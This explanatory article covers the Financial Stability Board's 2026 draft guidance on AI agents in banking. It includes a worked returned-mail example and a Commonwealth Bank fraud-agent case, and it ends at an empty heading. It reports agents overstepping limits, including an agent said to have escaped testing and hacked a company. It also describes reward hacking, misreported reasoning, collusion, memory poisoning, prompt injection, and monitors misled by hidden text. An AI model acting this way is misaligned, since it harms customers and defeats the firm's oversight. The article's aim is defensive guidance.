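# The Financial Stability Board's call for guardrails on AI agents in banks

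## The Financial Stability Board and AI agents in finance

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance for financial firms on adopting artificial intelligence. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers every kind of AI that banks, insurers, asset managers and payment companies use. It proposes limits and human checks for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human oversight.

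The FSB offered the boards and senior managers of financial firms a "menu" of 12 sound practices. Four deal with how a firm governs AI as a whole, six with how it chooses, tests and supervises a particular use of AI, and two with cyber risks and outside suppliers. A large bank that relies on AI in a critical function would adopt more of them than a small insurer that uses it to summarise documents. In its press release, the FSB (2026) strongly encouraged boards to consult the practices, but said it did not intend to set an international standard, prescribe one approach or steer firms towards a particular technology. Firms that follow the practices must still comply with the law of the country where they operate.

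### What the FSB is and why its guidance binds no one

The FSB grew out of the global financial crisis. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, agreed to relaunch the Financial Stability Forum as the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate. They endorsed the FSB's Charter at their Pittsburgh summit that September, according to The Global Treasurer's *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability* (2009).

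The FSB's members include central banks, finance ministries, supervisors and other authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions. International financial institutions, sector groupings of regulators and committees of central bank experts are also members. Six regional groups connect the FSB with about 70 other jurisdictions. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB, and its secretariat is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Separate bodies write the detailed international standards for banking, securities markets and insurance. The FSB Charter makes the FSB responsible for keeping their work aligned and filling gaps between them.

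The FSB reports to the G20 through formal reports and letters from its chair. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 31 August, Bailey (2026) warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly fall and urged caution about the most advanced AI models. The guidance on AI was part of this reporting from the start. Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for it, said in June that the final report would be a "US G20 deliverable". The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026.

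None of this gives the FSB power over a bank. Under Article 10 of its Articles of Association (FSB, 2013), the FSB's decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and a member can step back from any decision that does not fit its own laws or policies. National and regional authorities make the rules that have legal force. The June draft is also weaker than some of the FSB's other output. FSB members have committed to lead by example in following international standards, but the FSB states that the sound practices are not a standard, so that commitment does not cover them.

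Voluntary guidance can still matter when supervisors write it. Bowman is Vice Chair for Supervision at the US Federal Reserve. Ho Hern Shin, who led the FSB's workstream on AI, is Deputy Managing Director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. The law firm Skadden told clients in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the practices draw together expectations already emerging among major regulators and are likely to influence supervision. Skadden sells regulatory advice, but its forecast is plausible, since an examiner whose own rulebook doesn't cover AI agents can at least take a list of questions from the FSB.

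### What an AI agent is

A credit-scoring model is a useful starting point because it does very little. A bank trains it on past loans with known outcomes, and training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its predictions match those outcomes. The model then takes the facts of a new application, such as income, debts and payment history, and returns a single estimate of the loan's risk. A loan officer or a fixed rule written by the bank then approves or declines the loan, with no further involvement from the model.

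Newer chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text to analyse and generate human language, and they write a reply to whatever the customer types. They can go wrong in more ways than a credit score can, since they may produce fluent statements that are false. But a basic chatbot produces only replies, and the customer decides what to do with them.

The FSB defines agentic AI as systems designed to perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, often making decisions and taking actions with limited human oversight. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, explains in more detail how an agent works. The agent starts from a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, picks a tool for each, checks the results, and revises its approach. A "tool" here is any other software the agent can operate, such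 as a database, a news feed, another AI model, or the interface through which a firm's systems accept instructions.

In trading, for example, the FSB describes agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for a trade. Suppose a fund manager asks such an agent to protect a portfolio against a fall in the euro. The agent plans the steps, then queries the holdings database to find out how much the portfolio holds in euros. It searches the news feeds and turns what it finds into a signal, a rough forecast of which way the euro will move. It fetches prices for two kinds of hedge, calculates the cost of each, finds that one has become expensive that morning, and drops it from the plan. It then writes instructions stating what to buy and how much. If the firm has given the agent permission to send orders, it sends the order. Otherwise, it leaves the instructions for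 a trader.

The FSB says firms are exploring chains of this kind, but it has so far found little evidence of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) in fully autonomous trading. The firm decides whether the agent in the example may send the order, and much of the guidance on agents concerns decisions like this.

An agent of this sort often relies on a language model to help choose its steps, so it does not follow a fixed script. In a worked example in the June draft, a firm pairs an agent for routine operational tasks with a language model, which introduces an element of chance. If the model produces a faulty output, the agent might repeat a task, do tasks in the wrong order, or try to work outside its assigned area. Such errors may be harder to catch in time than a bad number from a credit-scoring model, because the agent may already have acted on them by the time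 anyone looks.

In practice, these categories overlap. The FSB mentions chatbots and virtual assistants that handle payments and loan requests as well as questions. A chatbot that can choose on its own which of the bank's systems to call is in effect an agent. An agent can also use a credit-scoring model as one of its tools. The word "agent" describes how much a system can do without a person, and the same underlying model can power an agent in one firm and a simple drafting assistant in another.

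### How many financial firms use agents

Press reports on the guidance said that 52% of financial-sector respondents had adopted agentic AI. This figure comes from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and is not in the body of the June draft. The centre ran the survey online between October 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in April.

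The 52% adoption figure covers only the 352 financial firms among the survey's 628 respondents: 203 fintechs (technology-led financial companies, many of them small) and 149 traditional institutions. It excludes the 146 companies that sell AI and the 130 central banks and other regulators. "Adoption" includes three stages, called piloting, scaling and transforming, so a bank with a single trial counts the same as one that has rebuilt a department around agents. Of the financial firms, 29% (about 100) were piloting agents and 23% (about 80) had gone further. The university's own announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting" with agentic AI, which is more accurate than "adoption" for most of them.

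Fintechs were ahead of traditional institutions, with 57% at least piloting agents compared with 45%. Most of that lead came from firms still in the pilot stage, as 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had moved past it. Regulators trailed both groups, with 28% at least piloting agents for their own work.

The 52% figure may not represent the whole industry. Firms took part voluntarily and assessed themselves, and those keen on AI were probably more willing to answer, which would push the figure up. The sample's relatively high share of small firms pulls it down, since firms with fewer than 50 employees reported less use of agents (47%) than larger ones (57%). Only 19 of the 352 firms had more than 50,000 staff. The survey counts firms, so it doesn't measure what share of the world's lending or payments passes through an agent. As a rough check, the Cambridge researchers cite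 a separate 2026 survey by the chip maker NVIDIA, in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production, close to their own 23%. NVIDIA has an interest in high numbers, and both surveys rely on what firms report about themselves. The two surveys suggest that at the start of 2026 between a fifth and a quarter of the firms that answer such surveys had agents in working use, and the share has probably risen since.

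The survey shows more clearly how firms use AI in general, which is mostly for internal work. Process automation, data visualisation and software engineering were the most common uses at the pilot stage or beyond. This fits the FSB's account that banks are moving quickly in operations and risk management but remain cautious about using AI in core financial decisions. Some 55% of firms named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI. Traditional institutions were more worried than the regulators about losing oversight and the ability to do the work by hand (60% against 42%).

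### The path to the June draft

Before the June draft, the FSB had published three reports on AI, all focused on the financial system. The first, in November 2017, assessed what AI and machine learning might mean for financial stability. The second, in November 2024, updated that assessment and identified four weaknesses that could threaten the system: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets in which many firms' systems move together, cyber attacks, and poor models, data and governance. The third, in October 2025, covered how to monitor the spread of AI and the weaknesses that come with it. The June draft turned to what an individual firm can do and listed risks specific to agents. The FSB judged that, by then, adoption appeared to have sped up since the 2024 report.

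Ho's workstream was working on what Bowman called an "accelerated timeframe" when another concern became prominent in the spring of 2026. The AI developer Anthropic disclosed a model, Mythos, with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Financial authorities reacted within weeks. Canada's banking supervisor issued a bulletin on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in April. The Bank of England, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience in May. *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, by the law firm Linklaters, places the June draft in this context and opens with the worries that Mythos had prompted.

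The FSB's draft is less closely connected to the recent risks from frontier models than its timing suggests. The FSB stated in June that it had not designed the draft's practices for those risks, although some of them would help firms respond. Among cyber risks, the draft describes models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own. But its advice on agents is chiefly about those a firm itself uses, and a bank could supervise all of its own agents well and still face an attacker using a frontier model.

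From draft to final text the guidance took a little over four months:

- 10 June 2026: the FSB published the draft with seven questions for respondents. One asked whether the practices struck the right balance between AI of all kinds and newer forms such as agents.
- 22 July: comments fell due. The FSB (2026) published the responses in August, among them submissions from the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab.
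- 15 October: the FSB published the final guidance, with stronger recommendations on human oversight of agents, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

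## The June 2026 draft: risks of AI agents and proposed guardrails

The first four of the 12 sound practices apply to the whole firm. The board of directors keeps the use of AI in line with the firm's strategy and risk appetite (1), and the firm defines responsibilities (2), brings AI into its risk management and documents each use (3), and adapts as the technology changes (4). The next six apply to each use case, or particular application of AI. The firm assesses the use case's importance and risk (5), selects a suitable model or system (6), keeps the data fit for purpose (7), determines how well people can understand the outputs and informs those affected (8), tests and monitors performance (9), and arranges human oversight (10). The last two cover cyber risks (11) and outside AI suppliers (12).

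None of these 12 statements mentions agents. The FSB's advice on agents is in the text below the statements, mainly under practices 3, 5, 10 and 11. Its list of the risks agents pose comes much earlier and fills little more than a page. RGP's *Response to Consultation*, one of the submissions on the draft, objects that the draft supports the benefits of AI with detailed case studies but presents the risks largely as general bullet points. The objection is fair for agents, because the draft gives each risk a few sentences and no real case, and firms have to work out which guardrail addresses which risk.

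Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle returned mail. When a letter comes back undelivered, the agent reads a scan of the envelope and looks up the customer. It then searches the bank's records and outside databases for a newer address, updates the customer's file, and resends the letter.

### Why a minor task can carry a high risk

If the returned-mail agent stopped working for a week, the bank's main problem would be a backlog of returned mail. In the FSB's terms, the use case has low materiality because it matters little to the bank's viability, critical operations or legal duties. Risk is separate from materiality and concerns the features of a use case that could harm the bank or its customers. This agent can change the address on any account, so a thief who tricked it could have a customer's new bank card sent to the thief's address.

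The FSB gives the example of an agent that performs a minor task but has access to computer systems or large amounts of sensitive data. Such an agent could do serious damage if it exceeded its limits. The risk depends partly on the agent's autonomy, its access, the range of actions it can take, and how feasible it is for people to oversee it.

Firms following the draft assess risk twice, once as if no controls existed (inherent risk) and once with the controls in place (residual risk). The returned-mail agent would have high inherent risk, but its residual risk might be low if the bank let it only suggest new addresses for a clerk to confirm. The FSB recommends repeating the assessment at intervals and after events such as an incident or a drop in performance.

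The FSB gives examples of how much control to apply only where materiality and risk are both low, which calls for light procedures, or both high, which calls for rigorous ones. The returned-mail agent fits neither example because its materiality is low but its risk is not. A sensible reading is that an agent's risk should determine the limits on it, and its materiality should determine the bank's plans for coping without it. A bank that ranked its agents by materiality alone would put this one near the bottom and give it the weakest checks.

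### Inventories and certified agents

A bank needs to know which AI agents it has before it can assess them. The FSB warns of "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees adopt without permission. It reports that some large international banks use dedicated software to keep a central inventory of their AI use cases, recording each one's purpose, risk rating, dependencies, approvals and responsible staff. Some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. Skadden advised its clients to consider keeping such a central inventory.

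For agents, banks have added further entries: an identifier, the agent's components, the tools it can use and the guardrails around it. The identifier matters when something goes wrong. If 20 agents share one login, the records show only that the login changed an address, and nobody can tell which agent to stop. (The FSB took the comparison with staff further and suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees", a proposal it dropped in October.)

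Some banks build an agent once and use it in many places. For example, an agent that looks up addresses might serve the returned-mail team, the card department and the debt collectors. According to the FSB, some of these banks track the risks and permitted uses of the agent itself, and the more mature ones "certify" it. They review the agent, approve it for use within defined boundaries, and record its status and permitted scope in the inventory so that the next team that wants it can see what it may do.

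Certification saves repeated work, but a certificate describes the agent as it was on the day of the review. The FSB warns elsewhere in the draft that suppliers may change an AI system's underlying model without adequate notice. A certified agent may then behave differently while its inventory entry stays the same. The FSB does not say when a certificate should lapse. Its general advice on reassessing risk suggests that a bank should at least review the agent again when the underlying model changes, so the bank's contract has to require the supplier to disclose such changes.

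### Unauthorised actions

An agent works towards a goal that rarely specifies everything the agent must not do. The FSB warns that agents can also set or modify their own objectives as they learn from their surroundings, and so may take illegal, unethical or unauthorised actions. These actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. If a bank tells its agent to clear a backlog of returned letters, for example, the agent might begin closing the accounts of customers it can't trace, who would find out when their payments failed.

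The draft includes no real case of this. One occurred outside banking in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune.

The most direct guardrail is for the firm to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never take. The FSB suggests approval checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent. It lists extra controls for agents that make payments, such as a second approval above a certain value. Boards can also rule out whole uses, and the FSB's example is fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. In the returned-mail case, the bank might let the agent resend letters without approval, require approval before it changes the address on any account with a card on order, and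 prohibit it from closing accounts.

The bank could enforce that prohibition by writing "never close an account" into the agent's instructions, but a language model may misread an instruction, and an attacker may manipulate it into ignoring one. If the agent's login has no permission to close accounts, the agent cannot close one in either case. The FSB discusses permissions in a separate section on cyber security, though they are often what keeps an agent within its limits.

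Firms can also test an agent's limits through red-teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses, for instance by trying to coerce an agent into acting outside those limits. In one of the FSB's illustrations, a firm starts with a few agents on simple operational tasks, and staff try to make an agent take forbidden actions, such as getting into financial accounts. Meanwhile, the firm keeps its agents away from customers, financial accounts and work subject to legal or regulatory compliance. These restrictions are useful because red-teaming tests only the attacks that staff try, and the FSB notes that some faults may appear only once an agent is in live use.

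Some press coverage wrongly described approval checkpoints as a legal requirement. Times of AI's *Financial Stability Board Impels Stern Control as AI Stems Deeper Into Finance* said that "regulations require mandatory human approval" for major actions, such as transactions above a certain limit. The draft contains no regulations and gives no figure for any limit. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) correctly reported that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* likewise described the practices as proposed.

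The draft's wording is easy to misread as a legal requirement for human approval. The FSB describes its practices in the present tense, as things that "financial institutions" do, and one of them is to define actions that "require human approval". In that phrase, the firm sets the requirement for its own agent. In its firmer October guidance, the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for approval, but that guidance is also voluntary. Where a bank has a legal duty to put a person in charge of a decision, the duty comes from binding law, such as a national statute or an EU regulation.

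### Errors over many steps

An agent can stay within its permissions and still get the work wrong. It may have too little information, or its goal may not match what the firm wanted. The FSB also mentions reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a shortcut that earns a high score without achieving the intended result. Suppose the bank judges the returned-mail agent by how many letters leave the queue. The agent might clear a letter by re-entering the old address in a slightly different format, with "Apt 2" in place of "Flat 2", if the system counts that as an update. Mail to that customer would still be returned.

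An agent is more likely to make an error on a longer task. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 300-step task is about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, that chance rises to about 95%. To keep it below 1%, the agent could make no more than about one error in every 30,000 steps.

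In practice, errors probably cluster. An agent that misreads the name on an envelope may get the next dozen steps wrong for the same reason. If the average error rate stays the same, clustering means fewer tasks contain errors, but those tasks contain more errors on average. In the most extreme case, 0.1% of tasks would go wrong at all 300 steps and the rest would have no errors. However the errors are distributed, no more than 30% of tasks could contain one. The calculation also ignores the consequences of errors. Agents check results and correct some of their own mistakes, and many mistakes do no harm.

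Banks are still interested in longer tasks. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, had spoken of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that could run on their own for hours. He added that agents running longer than that were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

An agent can complete a task with a faulty step that goes unnoticed, so the FSB recommends that firms monitor and document each step. A log may include the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the outcome, along with the agent's interpretation of success. That interpretation might expose the trick with the address format. Staff can use the logs to trace a decision after a complaint, or compare many runs to learn how the agent usually behaves.

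The bank's own systems can record which databases an agent opened, but the reasoning in the log comes from the language model. In an example about an insurer, the FSB mentions recent research showing that a model may describe one set of steps while using another. An investigator should therefore rely more on the record of what the agent did and treat the logged reasoning as a lead to follow up.

Testing an agent is harder than testing a credit-scoring model because the tester has to judge whether the agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. The FSB calls such testing an active area of research. In one of its examples, staff run the same tasks repeatedly at different times and look for differences. The firm could also give the agent a checklist and have staff investigate any departures from it. A person who reviews the work every 100 steps can also catch a mistake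 before the agent builds on it further. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, there is about a 10% chance of an error in each 100 steps.

### Data breaches and manipulated memory

The FSB says an agent could expose or alter sensitive data if an attacker exploits a weakness in the agent, or if the agent fails to identify the data as sensitive. For example, the returned-mail agent might send a customer's entire record to an outside address database because a fuller query brings a better match.

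The FSB recommends giving agents, and any sub-agents they call on, only the permissions and access they need for their tasks. This principle, known as least privilege, limits the damage an agent can do if something goes wrong. The returned-mail agent, for example, needs names and addresses but not account balances, so denying it access to balances prevents it from leaking them.

An agent chooses its own steps, so its designers cannot list in advance everything it will need. If they grant too little access, the agent keeps failing, and someone will be tempted to grant too much. A partial solution is the "dynamic" access management the FSB recommends for agents, which grants, changes or withdraws permissions in real time as the context changes. The returned-mail agent could open a customer's record while it worked on that customer's letter and lose access once the letter went out. If it began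 opening hundreds of records an hour, the system could cut it off without waiting for a person. Logs can also help, because queries to databases outside the task can reveal that an agent is drifting beyond its scope or that someone is misusing it.

A firm can also attach instructions to the data itself, stating how sensitive it is and how it may be used. The FSB says these labels can act as guardrails on what an agent does. They are weaker than access rights if they work only when the agent reads and obeys them.

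None of this does much against manipulated memory. Many agents consult stored documents or notes from earlier work before they act. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false material in that store to influence the agent's behaviour over time. For example, a fraudster might send the bank a series of letters that name the same forwarding company as the source of customers' new addresses. If the agent saves this pattern in its notes, it may come to treat the company as reliable and, months later, accept the fraudster's address from it. Prompt injection works faster, because the agent immediately acts on an instruction hidden in a single item. Poisoned memory is harder to clean up, because the false material stays in the store even after the agent is restarted.

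The FSB's suggestions here are mostly general. Firms can check where data came from, compare datasets, track changes in a model's behaviour, and use AI-powered firewalls against prompt injection. The FSB also recommends several layers of defence, so that the others hold if one fails, partly because advanced AI systems can sometimes defeat particular layers, such as detection. For the returned-mail agent, the best layer might be an old-fashioned phone call to the customer. If no new address took effect until the customer confirmed it by phone, the fraudster would usually fail even after fooling the agent.

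### Connected systems and other agents

Other parts of the bank use the addresses that the returned-mail agent records. The card department mails new cards to them, and the tax-reporting system may use them to decide which country's rules apply. One wrong entry can therefore cause problems in work the agent isn't involved in. More broadly, the FSB is concerned that agents connect to databases, IT systems, programming interfaces and other agents, and could disrupt any of these if they malfunction or an attacker takes them over.

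The draft recommends that firms define what an agent may interact with and, where appropriate, keep that list short until they are confident that the agent is safe. Firms can also separate their most valuable systems from the rest of the network. Both measures limit how far a fault can spread.

When a fault spreads, someone has to be able to stop it. The FSB uses "kill switch" for a range of mechanisms, from complete shutdown, which firms can use to disable algorithmic trading, to a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation. A gradual handover is useful because complete shutdown can leave work unfinished. If the bank halts the returned-mail agent after it has changed an address but before it has resent the letter, somebody has to find the unfinished cases. Complete shutdown also requires that people can still do the work by hand. A kill switch prevents only further damage, so it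 is much less useful where an agent's actions are hard to reverse.

Two agents can cause problems together even when each works as intended. Suppose a second agent tidies the bank's data and treats unconfirmed address changes as mistakes. The returned-mail agent enters a new address, the tidying agent restores the old one, the letter comes back, and the cycle repeats until somebody notices. The FSB warns of such unforeseen behaviour, and also that agents might collude with each other, for example to delete code or overwhelm a system with traffic. It gives no example of collusion at a financial firm, and accidents like the address loop seem to be the more ordinary danger.

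The draft recommends testing how agents interact, both before and after deployment. In *Response to Consultation*, Ramasamy argued that these interactions needed more detailed treatment, because firms were already deploying systems in which different AI components handle successive stages of a workflow. The risk in such a system lies in the hand-offs between components. A bank that certifies its agents one at a time tests none of their interactions, and the number of possible combinations supports Ramasamy's criticism. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 50 agents form 1,225, not counting groups of three or more.

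### Comparing the forms of human oversight

Under practice 10 the FSB describes six common forms of human oversight.

| Form | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | Decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or only when needed | Routine work with recognisable signs of trouble, such as a chatbot that alerts staff when a customer is frustrated |
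| Human-in-command | Set the system's autonomy and limits without reviewing each decision | Highly autonomous systems, including agents |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors performance | Firms with many AI uses to watch |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Systems that can do damage quickly, such as trading algorithms |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and put wrong outcomes right | Decisions about customers, such as refusing a loan |

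A bank could easily use all six of these on one agent, although The Asian Banker's term for them, "oversight models", makes them sound like alternatives. Managers would set the returned-mail agent's limits, a clerk would approve its riskiest changes, and other staff would respond to alerts about the rest. The bank would keep a way to stop the agent, and a customer whose address was wrong could complain to a person.

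Having a person approve every decision is an effective safeguard only if that person pays attention. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception about AI. People tend to trust automated output without checking it (automation bias), so a clerk who has approved 400 correct addresses in a row will probably approve the next one. The FSB says oversight is meaningful only if people have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating cases where they approve everything or override the agent so often that it seems badly misaligned. A very high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything from a good agent. A bank could test whether reviewers are checking by adding known errors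 to the queue.

Having people step in only when needed saves a lot of labour, provided that something signals the need. The FSB's examples of such signals include an output with a low confidence score, a frustrated customer, and more requests than the system can handle. An agent that is confident but wrong may trigger none of these. This form of oversight suits work in which mistakes are noticed early and cost little to correct.

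Under human-in-command oversight, people set limits on the AI beforehand instead of trying to catch individual mistakes. The Asian Banker understood the FSB to favour it for agents because reviewing decisions one by one does not scale, but in its passage on human-in-command, the FSB says only that it is aimed at highly autonomous AI, such as agents. It fits best where the bank could tolerate the worst thing the limits allow. By that standard, it would suit an agent that can only resend letters, but would be a poor choice on its own for one that can change any address unchecked.

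The FSB recommends defining triggers for moving from one form of human oversight to another, based on performance or on requests from users. For example, a clerk might approve every address change for the first three months, then check only a sample if corrections were rare, and go back to approving all of them if the error rate rose.

### When people cannot keep pace

The last agent risk concerns oversight. The FSB says that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as their use grows, so an agent may depart from what the firm intended without staff knowing or being able to intervene. If the returned-mail agent handled 1,000 letters a day at 300 steps each, a person spending ten seconds on every step would need about 833 hours to review one day's work. The bank would need more than 100 clerks to monitor this one agent.

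The FSB also holds that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable, even when machines do most of the monitoring. Machine monitoring and human accountability are compatible if people answer for the decisions they still make, such as what an agent may do and when to stop it. The head of a trading desk already answers for algorithms that act faster than anyone can follow. In May, before the draft appeared, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability.

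This kind of accountability can be ineffective. A manager might answer for 40 agents, hear about problems a day late and be unable to reverse what the agents have done. That manager would have every incentive to intervene, and perhaps the authority, but not the ability, and so would fail the FSB's test of meaningful oversight. Disciplining the manager afterwards would not help a customer whose card was sent to a thief.

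A better answer appears in the section on risk assessment, where the FSB includes the feasibility of human oversight among the factors a firm should consider. If people can't oversee an agent properly, the firm has a reason to rate the use case as riskier. It can then limit what the agent may do, or decide not to use one for that work, a choice the FSB expressly leaves to firms. A bank that followed this approach would give its agents no more autonomy than its people could supervise, and would lose some of the speed and savings it wanted from them.

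### AI that monitors other AI

The alternative is to have AI do more of the supervising. The FSB says that detecting agents' errors may sometimes require another agent or another form of AI, and that AI-in-the-loop may become warranted as firms use more AI. The Asian Banker reported that the idea was spreading beyond the FSB. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, said in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which AI assesses other AI systems.

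A hypothetical example shows the appeal of AI monitors. Suppose most of the returned-mail agent's errors are harmless, but about one of the 1,000 letters it handles each day leads to real harm. Staff who check 20 letters a day at random will find a harmful case about once every 50 days. Now suppose an AI monitor reads all 1,000 letters, catches 95% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Staff will then check about 21 letters a day, which is nearly the same amount of work, and find almost 50 times as many harmful cases.

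The main objection is that the agent and its monitor may fail in the same way. A bank would probably get its 95% figure by testing the monitor on errors the bank had planted. In live work, an agent's mistakes are often outputs that its underlying model rates as correct, so a monitor built on the same model may miss them. If the monitor misses half of the harmful cases instead of 5%, one gets through every two days instead of every 20. Text that an attacker hides in a letter to mislead the agent may also mislead a monitor that reads the same letter.

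The FSB does not discuss this objection where it recommends AI monitoring, but other parts of the draft support it. The FSB warns in its discussion of suppliers that reliance on common models can lead many firms to behave alike, and the same reasoning applies to two systems within one bank. It also says that benchmarking, or comparing one model's output with another's, helps most when the second model offers a different perspective, for example by using different data or methods. Monitoring is a similar check, so a bank should want a monitor that differs from the agent it watches.

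Checking the agent with a model from another supplier helps but may not be enough, since there are few suppliers and their models may have been trained on much the same text. Checks that use no language model are more clearly independent. A fixed rule could block a second address change on the same account within a month, and a counter could raise an alert when the agent opens too many records. Such checks are crude and will miss anything their designers did not foresee, but clever wording in a letter can't change how they work.

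The bank can also give the monitor only the record of the agent's actions, not the letter itself. Instructions hidden in the letter are then less likely to reach the monitor, but it also has less information about why the agent acted.

All of these arrangements still require human work. In the FSB's examples, staff continue to review a sample of what agents have done. A bank that adds an AI monitor should draw part of that sample from the cases the monitor passed. Otherwise, the bank may not learn what the monitor misses until customers complain.

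## A bank's fraud-detection agent

The June draft includes a case study of an agent that a large international bank uses against fraud. The agent looks for new patterns of fraud and scams, then drafts rules to stop them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The FSB does not name the bank, but the case matches a statement that Commonwealth Bank of Australia issued on 24 April (CommBank, 2026). The statement described an agent with the same purpose and approval step, and gave the same figures for build time, signals monitored, rules affected and the fall in losses.

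### From a suspicious pattern to a working rule

A fraud rule determines how a bank's payment systems handle a payment that meets certain conditions. For example, the systems might hold the payment until the customer confirms it. Commonwealth Bank has about 3,000 of these rules, according to the bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention*. Rules go out of date because thieves learn what triggers them and change their methods.

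The bank already had AI systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments, online transfers and customers' activity in its app. Its data scientists and engineers built the agent on top of these systems in three months. The agent runs around the clock. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses how severe the pattern is, analyses the context and proposes a rule.

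Suppose 60 cards are each used to pay less than A$2 at the same newly opened online shop, and within an hour several of them are used to buy expensive gift cards elsewhere. Thieves often test stolen card numbers with tiny payments, so the agent checks how much money has been spent and whether the payments to the shop have an innocent explanation, such as a sale. It then drafts a rule that holds any gift card purchase above A$200 if the card has just been used for a tiny payment to a new shop. An analyst tests the draft on last month's payments and finds that it would have stopped 50 thefts but also 4,000 honest purchases. The analyst limits the rule to cards that have never been used to buy a gift card before, and approves it.

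From then on the rule works without the agent. But the agent learns from how its rules perform in use, according to Australian Broker's *CBA rolls out new AI as mortgage fraud runs rampant*, so a rule that annoys too many honest customers should influence the rules it drafts later.

### What the numbers can show

The bank's fraud losses were more than 20% lower in the last six months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. These periods are the first halves of its 2026 and 2025 financial years, which end in June.

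The FSB says the agent helped cause this fall. In April, CommBank said only that its "fraud detection technology" had played a role, and that technology includes much more than the agent. CommBank didn't say when the agent went live. If it started in October 2025, it was running for only half of the later six-month period, and losses in those three months would have had to fall by 40% for the agent alone to account for a 20% fall over all six. If it started in 2026, it could not have contributed to the fall.

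Even with a known start date, a comparison of two periods has no control group, so it cannot separate the agent's effect from that of other changes. Thieves may have moved to other banks or other methods. The bank was also spending on other defences. CommBank (2026) reported in February that it had invested more than A$900 million in the 2025 financial year to protect customers from fraud, scams, cyber threats and financial crime. One of those defences, NameCheck, compares the account details a customer enters with available data before a payment goes out. It dates from 2023, so it was in place in both periods, but it could still have contributed if more customers heeded its warnings in the second.

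The bank could easily have run a better test by applying the agent's rules to a random half of its cards for a few months and comparing losses on the two halves. It could also have published how often the rules held honest customers' payments. A bank can always cut fraud by blocking more payments, so a fall in losses means little without the number of false alarms. The bank processes more than 20 million payments a day, and a rule that wrongly held one in 1,000 would inconvenience about 20,000 people daily.

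The agent has also helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. This shows that analysts use it heavily, but not that the rules are better, since changing a threshold from A$200 to A$250 counts as an update. The figure of 80 million signals describes the scale of the bank's older monitoring systems, not how well the agent performs.

The case is much better evidence that an agent can fit into a bank's fraud work than that this one has cut losses by a fifth. Still, a bank that can write rules faster probably stops some fraud sooner, and the three-month build suggests that other large banks with good data could build a similar agent.

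### Why this agent is easy to supervise

The agent proposes actions, and people decide whether to take them. It can't block a card or hold a payment, so if it misreads a pattern, the immediate result is that an analyst sees a bad draft.

The analysts can also manage the review, because one rule covers a whole class of payments and takes only a minute or two to read. They could not approve 20 million payments a day individually. According to CommBank's article on scam prevention, its teams worked with the agent to update most of the 3,000 rules "in recent months". If that took six months, they handled at least 12 rules per working day, which is a reasonable load for a team.

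A rule is also easier to check than most of what an agent produces. The analyst doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at it, because the bank can run the rule on past payments and count the thefts and the legitimate purchases it would have held. If the rule works badly in live use, the bank can withdraw it. The rule will already have inconvenienced customers whose payments it held, but that is less harmful than an agent sending money to a thief.

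In the approval step, analysts see only what the agent proposes, so if it misses a new kind of fraud, they have nothing to approve or reject. To find what the agent missed, the bank has to look at frauds that customers reported but no rule caught.

Approving a rule also has larger consequences than approving a decision about one payment, because a bad rule may repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. The arrangement therefore depends on the analysts actually checking rules before they approve them.

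### Evidence on automation bias

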